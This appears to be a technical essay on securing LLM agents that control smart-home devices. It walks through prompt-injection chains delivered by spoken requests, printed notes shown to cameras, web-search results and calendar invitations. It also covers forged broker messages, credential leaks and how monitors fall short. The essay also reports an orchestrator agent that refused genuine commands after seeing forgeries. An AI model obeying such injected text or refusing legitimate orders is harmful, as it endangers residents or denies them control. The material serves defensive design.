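The attacker can also choose when the default applies. If the door unlocks whenever the smoke alarm stops responding, a burglar only needs to jam the alarm's radio. If the door stays locked, jamming the radio during a fire masks the alarm.

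A thumb-turn on the inside of the door removes much of the difficulty, because residents can get out whatever the software does and the door can stay locked from the outside. This doesn't help somebody who can't reach the door, and the fire brigade may have to break it down. The gateway can also require more evidence for riskier actions. One report should be enough to turn on the lights and wake everybody, since a false alarm does little harm. Unlocking the door can wait until a second sensor or an adult confirms the alarm. Nobody needs to get out of an empty house, but the gateway would need more telemetry to determine that the house was empty.

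### A fixed optimiser between the model and the action

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) assume in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* that an attacker can influence telemetry. Their system, ASPO, runs on a network gateway and doesn't operate household devices. When somebody attacks the network, it chooses from a catalogue of ten defences, including blocking listed addresses, dividing the network into segments and allowing only outbound connections.

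Their threat model has three equations. The first describes what the attacker does to the system's view of the situation at time *t*:

S̃ₜ = Sₜ + δₜ, with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ Δ

Ordinary software builds the context Sₜ from telemetry. Sₜ includes the type of attack, its severity, the system's confidence, supporting evidence and the available computing resources. The attacker changes Sₜ to S̃ₜ by adding a distortion δₜ no larger than Δ, for instance by sending traffic that looks like a different attack.

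The second equation covers the language model:

Cₜ = f_LLM(S̃ₜ, P)

The model reads the distorted context and the catalogue P, then proposes a set of candidate defences, Cₜ, which the attacker may well influence.

The third covers the decision:

Yₜᵈᵉᵗ = g(Cₜ, bₜ, M, B)

The function g is a fixed optimiser, an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input. It picks the combination of candidates with the highest score, subject to the resource budgets bₜ and to M, a table of defences that conflict with each other. B records which defences work well together. The result, Yₜᵈᵉᵗ, is the only combination the system may activate. Another language model audits the final plan and can reject it but can't substitute a different one.

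Jamshidi and colleagues trust the optimiser, the catalogue, the constraints and the program that checks the plan. They treat telemetry, network traffic and the model's candidates as possibly hostile. Under these assumptions, they guarantee that every combination the system activates comes from the catalogue, contains no conflicts and fits the budgets. An injected instruction therefore can't make the gateway run a command that isn't in the catalogue.

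The guarantee doesn't ensure that the system chooses a suitable defence. False telemetry can cause it to misidentify the attack and choose a useless or disruptive defence that still satisfies every constraint. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in a similar system for security teams, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Their model can only pick from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, but an attacker may still influence which action it picks and the action's target.

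The telemetry also reaches ASPO's optimiser more directly than the third equation suggests. The budgets bₜ are part of the context that the attacker can distort. The full scoring formula also uses the type of attack, its severity, the confidence and the evidence, all of which come from the same context. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that the decision stays the same if the distortion doesn't change which combination scores highest, but a defender would want to know whether it does.

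ASPO was tested on ten Raspberry Pi computers with recorded attack traffic. The optimiser's final gate rejected 496 of 500 plans in one test and 995 of 1,000 in another, and each time the system fell back on a minimal defence, such as limiting the rate of traffic. The paper presents this as proof of strict enforcement, but it also means that the language models contributed to the response in fewer than 1% of cases. The listed reasons account for only 22 rejections in the first test and 40 in the second, leaving most unexplained. The tests also took the type of attack from the recording's correct labels, so they provide little evidence of how the system copes with false information about the attack.

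In the example home, the equivalent catalogue would contain "lock the front door" and "unlock the front door". An optimiser of this kind would stop the model from inventing a command, but it would let the false smoke alarm trigger the unlock command, because that command is in the catalogue, conflicts with nothing and uses hardly any power. The bound Δ doesn't suit a smoke report well either, because the report is either yes or no and the smallest possible distortion reverses it.

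### Whether models notice that something is wrong

A language model that reads all the home's telemetry might detect a false reading that a simple rule would accept. For example, it could detect that the smoke alarm has gone off at night while all other sensor readings are normal.

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability on 4,400 samples, half normal and half abnormal. Of these, 2,000 are snapshots of 62 devices at one moment. An anomaly in a snapshot might be a heater and an air conditioner running together. The other 2,400 are sequences of events, and an anomaly there might be a humidifier that stays on while the air gets drier. The table gives results for four of the models.

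| Model | Abnormal snapshots caught | Normal snapshots flagged | Abnormal sequences caught | Normal sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms but missed about half of the abnormal sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all of them, mainly because it labelled most sequences abnormal.

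Even GPT-5's 5.5% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a real home, where far fewer than half of all snapshots are abnormal. If GPT-5 checked the house every hour, it would raise about 1.3 false alarms a day. If one snapshot in 1,000 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine, and the adults would soon stop reading the alarms.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. A few worked examples also improved most of the models' scores. But detecting an attack is harder in one respect than the task they were given. Zou and colleagues made the anomalies by editing normal records so that something no longer fitted, whereas a burglar who fakes a smoke alarm wants the record to look like an ordinary fire.

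An agent that uses cameras and microphones also has to judge whether what it sees and hears calls for action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, acted out and filmed scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. They scored 17 clips. In 14, the right response was not to act without checking first, for example when somebody on television spoke a command or a yoga pose looked like a fall. The other three clips, two with a genuine command and one with a real fall, called for action.

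The evaluation uses two error measures because accuracy alone is misleading here. A system that never acted would be right on 14 of the 17 clips, or 82%.

- The **unsafe-execution rate** is the share of the 14 no-action clips on which the system acted. Lower is better.
- The **safe-completion rate** is the share of the three action clips on which it acted. Higher is better.

| System | Acted when it shouldn't have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
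|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Two models, with a third to settle disagreements | 1 | 1 |
| Seven other model configurations | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The detectors acted on all 17 clips, and all nine model configurations missed the fall. In the best case for the models, one configuration carried out one of the three actions.

These samples are far too small to estimate how often such systems fail. With only three action clips, one more success would raise a safe-completion rate by 33 percentage points. If those clips were a random sample, a configuration that completed none of them could still have a true rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. All nine misses of the fall are verdicts on the same clip. The detectors' row is weaker evidence still, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run any detectors. They wrote down what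 a simple one would do, and they had put something in every scene that would set it off.

The vision models gave much the same answers, including the wrong ones, when the researchers repeated the test five times, but a model that also processed sound changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that always choosing correctly between the detectors and the vision model would give the right answer on 16 of the 17 clips, but they haven't built a system that can make that choice. For falls, they suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to raise alarms and a model to filter out false ones. In their own test, six of the nine configurations would have cancelled the alarm for the real fall, and the other three would have asked the user, who had fallen. An unnecessary call to a relative does little harm, so the sensor should be able to trigger that call without confirmation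 from the model.

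## Where the trust boundaries lie between a request and a moving device

At each step between the adult's request and the bolt turning, one part of the system receives something from another and has to make assumptions about it. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) stresses that the trust boundary is the change in assumptions, not the interface where that change happens, so the receiving part must work out what it has been given before relying on it. A tool call to unlock the front door proves only that the model produced that text. An approval tapped on an adult's phone proves that somebody holding the unlocked phone tapped it, which is better but not conclusive evidence that the adult approved.

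### The crossings in the example home

If the assistant, gateway and broker all run on the computer in the cupboard, and the model runs on a company's servers, data crosses a trust boundary in seven places.

The adult's words reach the assistant as text, with no proof of who spoke. They may come from outside the house. Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, the guide to using Claude as the hub's assistant, includes a sample automation that passes incoming Telegram messages to the agent. Some sentences never reach the model, because the hub first checks whether they match trigger phrases that the owner has set. The diagram therefore needs two arrows from the adult, one of which bypasses the model.

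Next, the assistant sends the model provider a prompt containing the request, the device list and perhaps the calendar, and the provider returns a plan. The household has to trust the provider with its data but should not trust the plan.

Outside content enters the prompt from the calendar, email, web pages and camera images. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating content from untrusted sources as hostile. It also recommends treating the model's output like code from an untrusted programmer, which a separate component must validate before it runs.

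That validation belongs at the boundary between the assistant and the gateway, where a proposal can become a command. This boundary is easy to leave off a diagram because both programs run on the same computer in this home.

The gateway then sends the command through the broker to the device, which must trust that the message came from the gateway. The device moves the window, and someone's hand may be on the frame. Telemetry returns by two routes, one to the gateway, which uses it to apply its rules, and one to the model, which receives it as text.

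| Crossing | One threat | Assumption it breaks | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | The child asks for the door to be unlocked | Whoever speaks may give orders | The gateway, if it requires an adult's approval |
| Assistant to model provider | Another server poses as the provider and returns its own plan | The reply comes from the chosen model | The assistant, by verifying the server's certificate |
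| Outside content to prompt | A stranger's invitation contains an instruction | Calendar text is only information | The assistant, by leaving out text the model doesn't need |
| Assistant to gateway | The plan opens a window that nobody ordered open | A well-formed tool call reflects an adult's wish | The gateway |
| Gateway to device | The guest's laptop publishes an unlock message | Every command on the broker came from the gateway | The broker, by limiting who may publish to the lock |
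| Device to room | The window closes on a hand | The frame is clear | The window's motor, if it stops when it meets resistance |
| Telemetry to gateway and prompt | An old "locked" report hides an open door | The report describes the door now | The gateway, by checking a signed time |

### What the robot analysis adds

Nagaraja and colleagues analysed a ground robot system with a similar layout of trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot. The server's boundary encloses the user interface, the program that builds prompts and the program that turns plans into commands. Six connections cross the boundaries. Five link the server to its operator, the cloud model, an external camera, outside services and the robot, and the sixth links the robot to its surroundings.

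At each trust boundary, STRIDE is applied to the messages that cross it and to the people or programs on either side. On the wireless link to the robot, an attacker could alter or replay a command, listen in, jam the signal, or pose as the server or the robot. The server could also run actions outside its mission because nothing restricts it to that mission. The same analysis of the link between gateway and lock shows that an attacker could replay an unlock command, eavesdrop to learn when people come home, jam a lock command, or use a laptop to pose as the gateway.

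They group the threats into three families and take each from a different public catalogue:

- Conventional cyber threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, come mainly from MITRE's ATT&CK.
- Adversarial threats are inputs made to fool a machine-learning model, such as a printed pattern that hides an obstacle from it. These come from MITRE's ATLAS.
- Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, come from a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications by OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

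All three families of attack occur together on the robot's wireless link. In a home, the clearest example is a doorbell camera connected to a model. An attacker could replace the video stream, wear a pattern that the vision model misreads, or hold up a sentence written for the language model. Encrypting and authenticating the stream would stop only the first of these attacks.

The analysis traces where a bad input could travel but doesn't show how often it would get through. Nagaraja and colleagues base each chain of events on attacks that other researchers have published. They didn't attack a robot themselves, and they name a test on a physical robot as a next step.

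Much of their map also applies to a home, particularly the route from a request through a cloud model to a command. The boundary around the server applies less well, because they assume that everything inside it runs on one host under common administration and that the people giving orders are authenticated operators. In a home, residents have different rights, and several manufacturers may be able to command their own devices directly.

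*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), which covers indoor farming, is a better guide here. It draws seven boundaries, including the physical perimeter, a device network whose protocols have no authentication, and the connections to equipment vendors' services. The flaw in DJI's servers belongs at this kind of vendor boundary. The robot's map has no arrow for a manufacturer that can send commands without going through the server.

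Some of the robot's dangers are smaller for home devices. If somebody jams the link, a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last movement. A lock stays as it is, although a boiler may keep heating. In a home, false GPS signals matter mainly for rules that depend on where the adults' phones are. Home commands are also easier to check, because a bolt has only two positions, while a robot's plan can combine any number of speeds and waypoints.

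### A direct instruction

The shortest of the paper's three attack chains starts with a malicious operator, or somebody who has taken over an operator's account. In the example home, it could start with the guest:

1. The guest, alone in the hall, asks the assistant to open the ground-floor window and words the request to sound like something the adults have arranged.
2. Speech recognition produces a correct transcript, which doesn't show whether the speaker has the right to open the window.
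3. The assistant sends the model the request, the device list and the owner's instructions, which may include a sentence saying that guests control only the lights.
4. The model accepts the guest's story and returns a plan to open the window.
5. The hub finds "open" among the window's functions and sends the command.
6. The window opens.

Nagaraja and colleagues break this chain into three conditions that must all hold: somebody delivers the instruction, the model produces an unsafe plan, and no later check catches it. Delivery is easy in a home because anyone in the hall can talk to the assistant. The household can choose a more resistant model but can't guarantee that it will never produce an unsafe plan. The household has the most direct control over the later check.

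The robot lacks that check, which Nagaraja and colleagues call a "semantic firewall", a component between the user and the robot that independently tests whether the plan is safe. It is easy to miss partly because the program receiving the plan and the program dispatching the commands are on the same side of a boundary, whereas the home's map has a separate crossing there.

A safety check works when somebody tells a robot to drive into a wall, but it is not enough when the guest asks to open a window, which may be perfectly safe on a mild evening. The home must also check whether the order came from somebody entitled to open the window, and a sentence about guests in the model's instructions can't do that.

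### Text in front of a camera

A stranger holds a printed sentence up to the doorbell camera. A vision model describes the image, and its description repeats the sentence. Later, an adult asks the assistant whether anyone has come to the door. The assistant puts the description into the prompt, and the language model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction and plans to unlock the door.

Nagaraja and colleagues call the weakness cross-modal translation, because a picture becomes language as it crosses a boundary. Misreading the note can change the agent's whole plan, whereas an ordinary vision system would only produce a wrong label. The system lacks a check that tracks which words came from the picture and would let the gateway refuse a command that depends on them.

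Home products already translate camera images into text. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a feature that replaces labels such as "animal detected" with fuller descriptions such as "dog barking and digging in garden". Google offers both short and long descriptions, and a long one has more room to repeat the text on a sign. An event the model recognises can start the automations that Engadget describes, so they don't need an adult to ask a question later.

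In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether printed notes could redirect a robot's plan. They photographed plastic fruit and vegetables on a table with three baskets and a note, then asked vision models what a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. The notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates are weak evidence of how a current device such as a doorbell would respond, because the models are older, they saw only still photographs, and no arm moved.

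More detailed commands didn't protect the models. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% for the simplest command. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. The models had generally read the note and followed it, so better image recognition wouldn't have solved the problem.

Masking all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading labels. Ignoring text can also be dangerous, as Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. A sign telling a car to turn right may guide it around a roadblock, belong to a nearby car park, or be an attacker's attempt to send it off a cliff, and the picture does not reliably show who put the sign there.

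All six existing defences tested discarded too many helpful signs. The proposed system, which uses separate agents for perception and decisions, preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. That is a good result for a general-purpose filter, but 3% is too high for a front door if a stranger can stand outside and try different notes.

Limiting what the agent may do in response to a sign can avoid much of this difficulty. One of Chang and colleagues' test notices warns that a microwave is out of use. The agent could respond by leaving the microwave off and telling an adult, which does little harm if the notice is false, but text in a picture should never be enough to make it open a door or window.

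### A tool on the provider's side

A language-model provider can run some tools itself. Home Assistant's owner can switch on web search, web-page retrieval and code execution for a Claude agent that also controls devices. All three run on Anthropic's servers. Suppose an adult asks whether it will freeze tonight and tells the agent to adjust the heating accordingly:

1. The assistant sends the request and the device list to the provider.
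2. The model decides to search the web, and the provider runs the search.
3. One of the results contains an instruction aimed at home agents.
4. The model follows it and adds opening the window to its plan.
5. The hub receives a weather forecast and two tool calls, one for the boiler and one for the window.

In the robot version, a compromised knowledge base contains the false claim that the site has suspended its obstacle-avoidance rules. Nagaraja and colleagues call this an unmediated boundary crossing. The outside text reaches the model unchecked because no component under the operator's control lies between them. They add that the server has no record that the model consulted outside content and no chance to validate the result.

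That is too pessimistic for some current services. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the client sees both the call and its result in the reply, although it doesn't run the tool. The result may not be readable, however. In a sample reply in Google Cloud's documentation, the client can read the address and title of each page found, but the text snippets are encrypted, although the model reads them unencrypted. A hub that received this reply could tell that the model had searched and which pages it found, but not what the snippets said.

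When the reply arrives, the web search is over, but the window command is still only a tool call that the hub hasn't carried out. There is therefore still time for the gateway to require an adult's approval, which it could do for risky commands in any conversation that included a web search. The assistant would have to send the record of the search with the tool call, because otherwise the gateway would receive what looks like an ordinary request to open a window. The adult might not notice anything either, because Home Assistant receives citations for Claude's answers but doesn't display them.

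The household can limit which websites the model reads, even if it can't inspect their content. Anthropic lets customers allow or block specific domains, either for one request or for their whole organisation. Home Assistant's settings for the Claude agent limit the number of searches but don't include a list of domains, so the owner would have to set one in the Anthropic account. A domain list helps less with sites where strangers can post.

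The page-retrieval tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal data by having the model put the family's meeting titles into a new address, as in one of the attacks on Gemini.

Home Assistant's *OpenAI* explains that with OpenAI's models, however, a separate model performs the search, and the text it retrieves is discarded once it has helped produce an answer. This makes an attack harder, because a planted instruction would reach the model that controls the devices only if the search model repeated it in the answer. The search model could do so, just as the vision model repeated the stranger's note.

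### Attacks that outlast the request

Each of these chains finishes within one request. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that planted text could also enter the robot's session memory or stored policies and influence later plans. Home Assistant limits one version of this problem because its chat sessions expire after five minutes and its Claude integration doesn't support Anthropic's memory tool.

Google's Home MCP gives attacks another way to persist. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* reports that connected agents have been able to create and manage household routines since an update on 11 November. If an injected instruction made an agent create a routine, the routine could run days later without the agent reading anything malicious again. A gateway that treats every standing rule as an adult's order would accept the routine. Creating a routine should therefore require at least as much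 evidence as its riskiest command.

### How the boundaries move with the agent

With Home MCP, the gateway is in Google's cloud. Claude or another outside agent sends its command to Google, which applies restrictions, including the block on unlocking doors. Tom's Guide reports that a user must first authorise the agent through OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to an account on another. Checks on Google's servers are hard for someone on the home Wi-Fi to tamper with, but also hard for the household to inspect.

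More telemetry also leaves the home. Agents can look through device and camera history, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*. If a window motor is linked to both Google and the household's own gateway, a command sent through Google may bypass the gateway, so each route needs its own check.

Running the model in the home removes the connection to the model provider and the attacks on that connection. Nagaraja and colleagues note that, in a robot, this would also concentrate all the processing on one device with limited resources. A local model would still be exposed to calendar invitations from strangers, which can contain malicious instructions.

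Boundaries that used to separate companies now run between parts of the same software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the code that runs such agents, identifies five such boundaries, including these three:

- Text enters the model's trusted instructions. In a home, this could be the name that a guest's phone sends to the network.
- A value reaches a part of the program that executes code. The model might supply a room name that the program then inserts into a system command.
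- An action reaches a resource such as a file. A tool meant to save a shopping list might be able to overwrite the gateway's rules.

The local model will probably be smaller too. Home Assistant recommends that people experimenting with one expose fewer than 25 entities, its term for individual devices and functions, and warns that smaller models make more mistakes. The shorter list at least limits what a mistake can affect. Zhan and colleagues add that small machines can't run a full set of safety checks. They suggest quick local checks, with slower checks in the cloud for high-stakes commands. That is sensible, but it restores the cloud connection that the owner may have wanted to avoid by running the model locally.

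In a deployment that mixes local and cloud models, the trust boundary can move while the agent is handling a request. One phone agent silently passed its job to a cloud provider because it had received too much data. Zhan and colleagues point out that an attacker could force this switch by overloading the local model. They propose either blocking the switch for sensitive data or recording it each time, but they haven't built or tested either measure.

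They also added a second phone agent to their testbed to operate devices whose apps have no interface for other software. The agent controls the app's screen much as a person would. If the lock's app were on such a phone, the command could go from the app to the manufacturer's servers and then to the bolt. The gateway in the cupboard could not refuse it, so the household would have to keep the app off that phone or restrict the app's account.

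### When the agent and the gateway share a process or credentials

An agent and a gateway can safely run on one computer if the operating system keeps them apart. Running them in the same process is much riskier, because code in a process can usually read and change everything else in it, including the gateway's rules, and can call the function that operates the lock without going through the gateway's checks.

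*AGATE* (2026) places its checks in the software around the model and states that they depend on the host intercepting each tool call, on authentic approvals, and on access controls that protect the policy. These dependencies remain even when the rest of the agent's software is left out of the trusted computing base. If a plug-in in the same process can overwrite the policy, the check can work as designed and still permit the wrong command.

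Injected text can rewrite the gateway's memory only through a tool that runs code or changes files. Home Assistant doesn't support Claude's command-line tool because the commands would run on the hub's side and could compromise its security. Households that need code execution can run it more safely in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

Sharing credentials can undo the separation even when the programs run in different processes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose developers found Home Assistant's language-model interface too narrow, so they connected the agent through the hub's general programming interface to simulate a privileged user's access. They wrote the agent's tools by hand to limit harmful actions and kept critical devices out of the test home. These precautions are useful, but the tools limit only what the model can request. Somebody who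 obtained a privileged token could bypass the tools and use the interface directly.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar problem in the original design of Anthropic's service for running agents. The code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to get Claude to read them, using an injected instruction, and could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the credentials out of reach of that code. For outside tools, a proxy now fetches the necessary credential from a vault and makes the call, so the agent's software never handles the credential.

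The example home could do the same by giving the lock's credential only to the gateway. This would prevent the agent from leaking the credential, but a gateway that carried out every request would still unlock the door if an injected plan included that step. The gateway therefore also needs its own rule about when the lock may open.

The agent must not hold any other credential that works on the lock. If the broker accepts the agent's login for the lock's commands, the agent can bypass the gateway and its rules. Home Assistant's Claude integration offers one set of tools limited to exposed devices and another that can access everything in the hub. The broader set works only for administrators and not through voice devices, but an administrator who enables it along with web search lets a model that can access the whole hub read pages written by strangers.

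## Who sent the command: identity and records on the home network

Suppose the gateway in the example home always blocks an unlock command for the front door unless an adult has ordered it. This rule covers only commands that reach the gateway, so it can't stop an "unlock" message that the guest's laptop publishes straight to the broker.

To prevent unauthorised unlocking, the gateway has to authorise commands correctly and the lock has to refuse commands from anywhere else, which many commercial devices have failed to do. *Who's In Control?* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examined 14 popular devices that accept commands through several separate systems, such as the maker's own app and Apple's HomeKit. Each system had full control of the device, and the systems generally didn't share their rules. In one attack, a homeowner manages a garage door through HomeKit and never sets up the maker's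 app. A short-term guest with the Wi-Fi password sets it up instead, and can still open the door after leaving. The paper's *attack demos* include a secret user on a Yale lock who could operate it after the owner had withdrawn access. The makers acknowledged the findings and may have fixed these flaws, but a lock with three control systems still needs a check on each one.

### What an encrypted connection proves

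Provenance is evidence of who issued a command, when, and in response to what, which is much more than an encrypted connection proves. For the night routine, it would show that the gateway sent the front door a lock command at 11.01 p.m. because an adult had asked for the house to be made ready.

TLS, the protocol that protects most web pages, can also protect MQTT. It hides messages from others on the network, reveals any changes made in transit, and lets a program confirm that it has reached the right broker. *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026) points out that without encryption, MQTT passwords travel in plain text. But TLS protects only the channel. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the broker has to decide separately who may publish what.

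The gateway's encrypted connection also ends at the broker, which decrypts the command and sends it to the lock over a different connection. The lock can verify that the command came from the broker, but not who gave it to the broker. OASIS, which publishes the MQTT standard, warns that programs on one broker have a "transitive trust relationship" with all the others that may publish on the same topics. The standard leaves each application's designers to provide proof of who sent a message. Sengul and Kirby's *RFC 9431* specifies a stricter scheme in which each program proves its permissions to the broker with a token tied to a cryptographic key. Even in this scheme, the sender doesn't sign the message for the device that receives it.

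Some devices don't use a broker. ESPHome, open-source software for cheap microcontrollers, can connect a device directly to Home Assistant and encrypt the traffic with a shared secret key. Anyone who knows the key can pose as the hub, so an adult who copies it into the agent's settings lets the agent bypass the gateway. Speed is a poor reason to leave the encryption off. Setting up a connection takes about 46 milliseconds on one common chip and 300 on an older one, according to ESPHome's own measurements, which González-Escarpeta and colleagues cite.

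### Four messages that the broker accepted

Zhan and colleagues tested provenance on their home-automation testbed, where three agents ran on OpenClaw. An orchestrator on a Mac mini used Claude Opus 4.6, an agent on a Motorola phone used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an agent on a small Intel computer used GPT-5.2 and passed commands to Home Assistant. The agents controlled five lights, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. Every message between the agents went through one MQTT broker inside an encrypted private network.

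Each message had fields for its sender, time, type and details, and an identifier linking it to related messages. The researchers audited 100 commands and found every field complete, but each agent had filled in its own fields and nothing verified them. When they tried four kinds of message that a malicious program might send, the broker accepted all of them.

| Message | Consequence | Remedy aimed at it |
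|---|---|---|
| No sender named | Nobody can trace the command | Signatures |
| Another agent named as sender | The log blames the wrong agent | Signatures |
| An old command sent again | The command runs a second time | Replay protection |
| A command published directly to a safety topic | The command skips the agents' own checks | Topic permissions |

Encrypting the network did not stop the malicious program because the program was already inside it. Such a program needs access to the broker, which it might get through a stolen password or a compromised plug-in.

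These results reflect the testbed's settings more than a limit of MQTT. A broker doesn't normally inspect a message's contents, so this one didn't reject false names. A broker can refuse messages to particular topics, but only if somebody has set it up to do so. The paper reports what the broker did but not how often each test moved a device. It also states that no open-source agent framework enforces provenance cryptographically, but its evidence covers only the frameworks the researchers used or examined.

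A forged command could also be missing from the log. The testbed copied agents' messages to a separate topic so that people could follow them on Telegram, but a malicious program could publish directly to an agent's inbox without sending the copy.

### Whether 117 milliseconds is enough to stop a lock

Zhan and colleagues argue that a safety monitor could intercept a bad lock command, because their system took about 117 milliseconds from command to confirmed change and a lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move. The measurement is useful and fairly consistent (95% of the 150 commands finished within about 152 milliseconds), but it doesn't show that anything could stop a lock.

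All 150 commands toggled a light. The testbed had no lock, and the paper gives no source for its figure of 500 milliseconds for the bolt. The total also includes 24 milliseconds for confirming the light's new state. A lock can't confirm that it has opened until the bolt stops, so a monitor that waited for confirmation would always be too late to keep the lock closed. By the paper's figures, the command would take about 65 milliseconds to reach the point where the hub sends it on, the bolt would take 500 and the confirmation 24, or nearly 600 in all.

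A monitor could instead read the command at the broker after about 36 milliseconds. It still couldn't stop the command, because MQTT sends each subscriber its own copy and the monitor can't recall the hub's. The monitor would have to send a "lock" command after the "unlock" one. That would take about another 93 milliseconds by the same route, and the motor would have to reverse in mid-movement. The attacker could then send "unlock" again.

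The monitor would also have to be an ordinary program, because a language model would be too slow. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) report that each step involving a language model typically takes one to five seconds in *HearthNet*, a later system from the same group.

If a gateway checks a command before sending it to the lock, the check does not have to be faster than the bolt. HearthNet's permission check took less than 0.01 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but a gateway can hold a command for as long as it needs, even if an adult takes ten seconds to find their phone and approve it.

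### Gaps in the record

An agent can also lose its connection. When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi and switched it to a USB connection, it took 35.7 seconds to reconnect. Restoring the network connection took nearly all of that time. In a separate test, reconnecting to the broker took about 9 milliseconds on average, so faster messaging software wouldn't help. The USB method is mainly a tool for developers, and the researchers expect a normal switch to a mobile network to be quicker.

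During the gap, the agent can't receive commands, add to the log or operate devices through the broker. If it operated a device just before losing contact, the log entry would arrive more than half a minute late. The danger is greatest with devices that the agent can reach another way, such as over Bluetooth, which it can still operate during the gap. An attacker who can jam the Wi-Fi can choose when the gap happens. Zhan and colleagues suggest postponing safety-critical actions while the network is unstable. This would work for opening a window to air a room, but not for unlocking a door in a fire.

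Even a complete log of commands may not show where the household's data went. In normal use, the testbed's device traffic stayed inside the private network, at about 805 bytes per operation. A comparable call to a cloud model sent about 3,244 bytes over the internet. When the overloaded phone agent silently switched to a cloud model, the messages on the broker looked the same as before. A household that wants to know where its data goes also needs a record of outgoing connections.

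### Two failures the researchers didn't expect

The agents' records of their shared work became inconsistent without any attacker being involved. The agents copied whole task descriptions into their messages instead of referring to one common file, and within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment through MQTT while its own Telegram session had no record of it. In the example home, one agent might have a note that the guest leaves on Sunday, while another has a newer note that the guest is staying until Monday. Both could then send commands that correctly identify their sender but are based on different rules.

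The researchers responded by keeping the shared record in Git, a version-control system that gives each saved version an identifier. HearthNet extends this by requiring each command to include the identifier of the version it relies on. In live tests, it rejected all five commands based on an outdated version and all five with expired or invalid permissions, and it rejected no valid commands. However, the tests used an honest agent that had crashed and restarted with old information, and the paper excludes compromised agents and replay attacks. A language model also issues the permissions, so an attacker who misled it might obtain a valid one.

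The other failure followed from the forgery tests. After seeing a series of forged messages, the orchestrator began to treat everything on the broker as possibly hostile and refused genuine commands until its operator confirmed them through Telegram. This caution was reasonable, since the agent could not tell genuine messages from forged ones, but it gives an attacker an easy way to deny residents control. If the guest's laptop published some obvious forgeries in the evening, the assistant might refuse to lock the door at 11 p.m.

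Signatures would help here, because the agent could ignore unsigned messages and keep accepting signed ones. The household also needs a way to give orders that doesn't depend on the broker, such as a button on the gateway or an ordinary key.

### Architecture and model-level defences

Zhan and colleagues conclude that architecture "determines security posture more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation". They compare a cloud agent with excellent safeguards, which still sends data to outside servers, with a local agent that has no safeguards but sends nothing outside and can be monitored quickly. Where an agent runs does affect how much data leaves the house. But the study can't show whether architecture matters more than the model's defences, because it never varied those defences and it excluded prompt injection, the main attack they are meant to stop.

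If a stranger's calendar invitation makes the agent open the window, the genuine agent sends a new command under its own name through the correct broker, and the log entry is complete. A model more resistant to manipulation might have prevented this, as might a gateway that requires an adult's order, but better identification of the agent would not. Improving the model would not stop the forged command from the guest's laptop, because that command never passes through the model.

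The paper's discussion also includes a more moderate view, which fits the evidence better, that a system needs defences in both the infrastructure and the agent. Even the orchestrator's refusal to take orders depended on the model as well as the architecture, since a conventional program wouldn't have decided to distrust the channel.

### Signing commands

Zhan and colleagues propose remedies that are well established in other networks, but they didn't build or test any of them on their agents.

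The gateway signs a command with a private key that it shares with no other device. The lock checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. The signature has to cover the device and the action, or an attacker could take the signature from "open the blinds" and attach it to "open the front door". HMAC needs less computation, but it gives the gateway and the lock the same secret. This would still stop the guest's laptop from forging commands, but the lock could forge the gateway's, so nobody could prove from the log which of the two had created a command. If every device shared a single secret, a hacked television could command the lock.

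It also matters which program signs the command. If the agent does, the signature proves only that the agent sent it, and an agent misled by an invitation will still sign the window command. *PCM* (2026) describes the same problem when one agent asks another to pay a refund. The signature identifies the sender, but the recipient needs to check the sender's claims. *PCM* proposes attaching log records that support each claim. In the home, the lock should accept only the gateway's signature, and the gateway should sign only after its own check.

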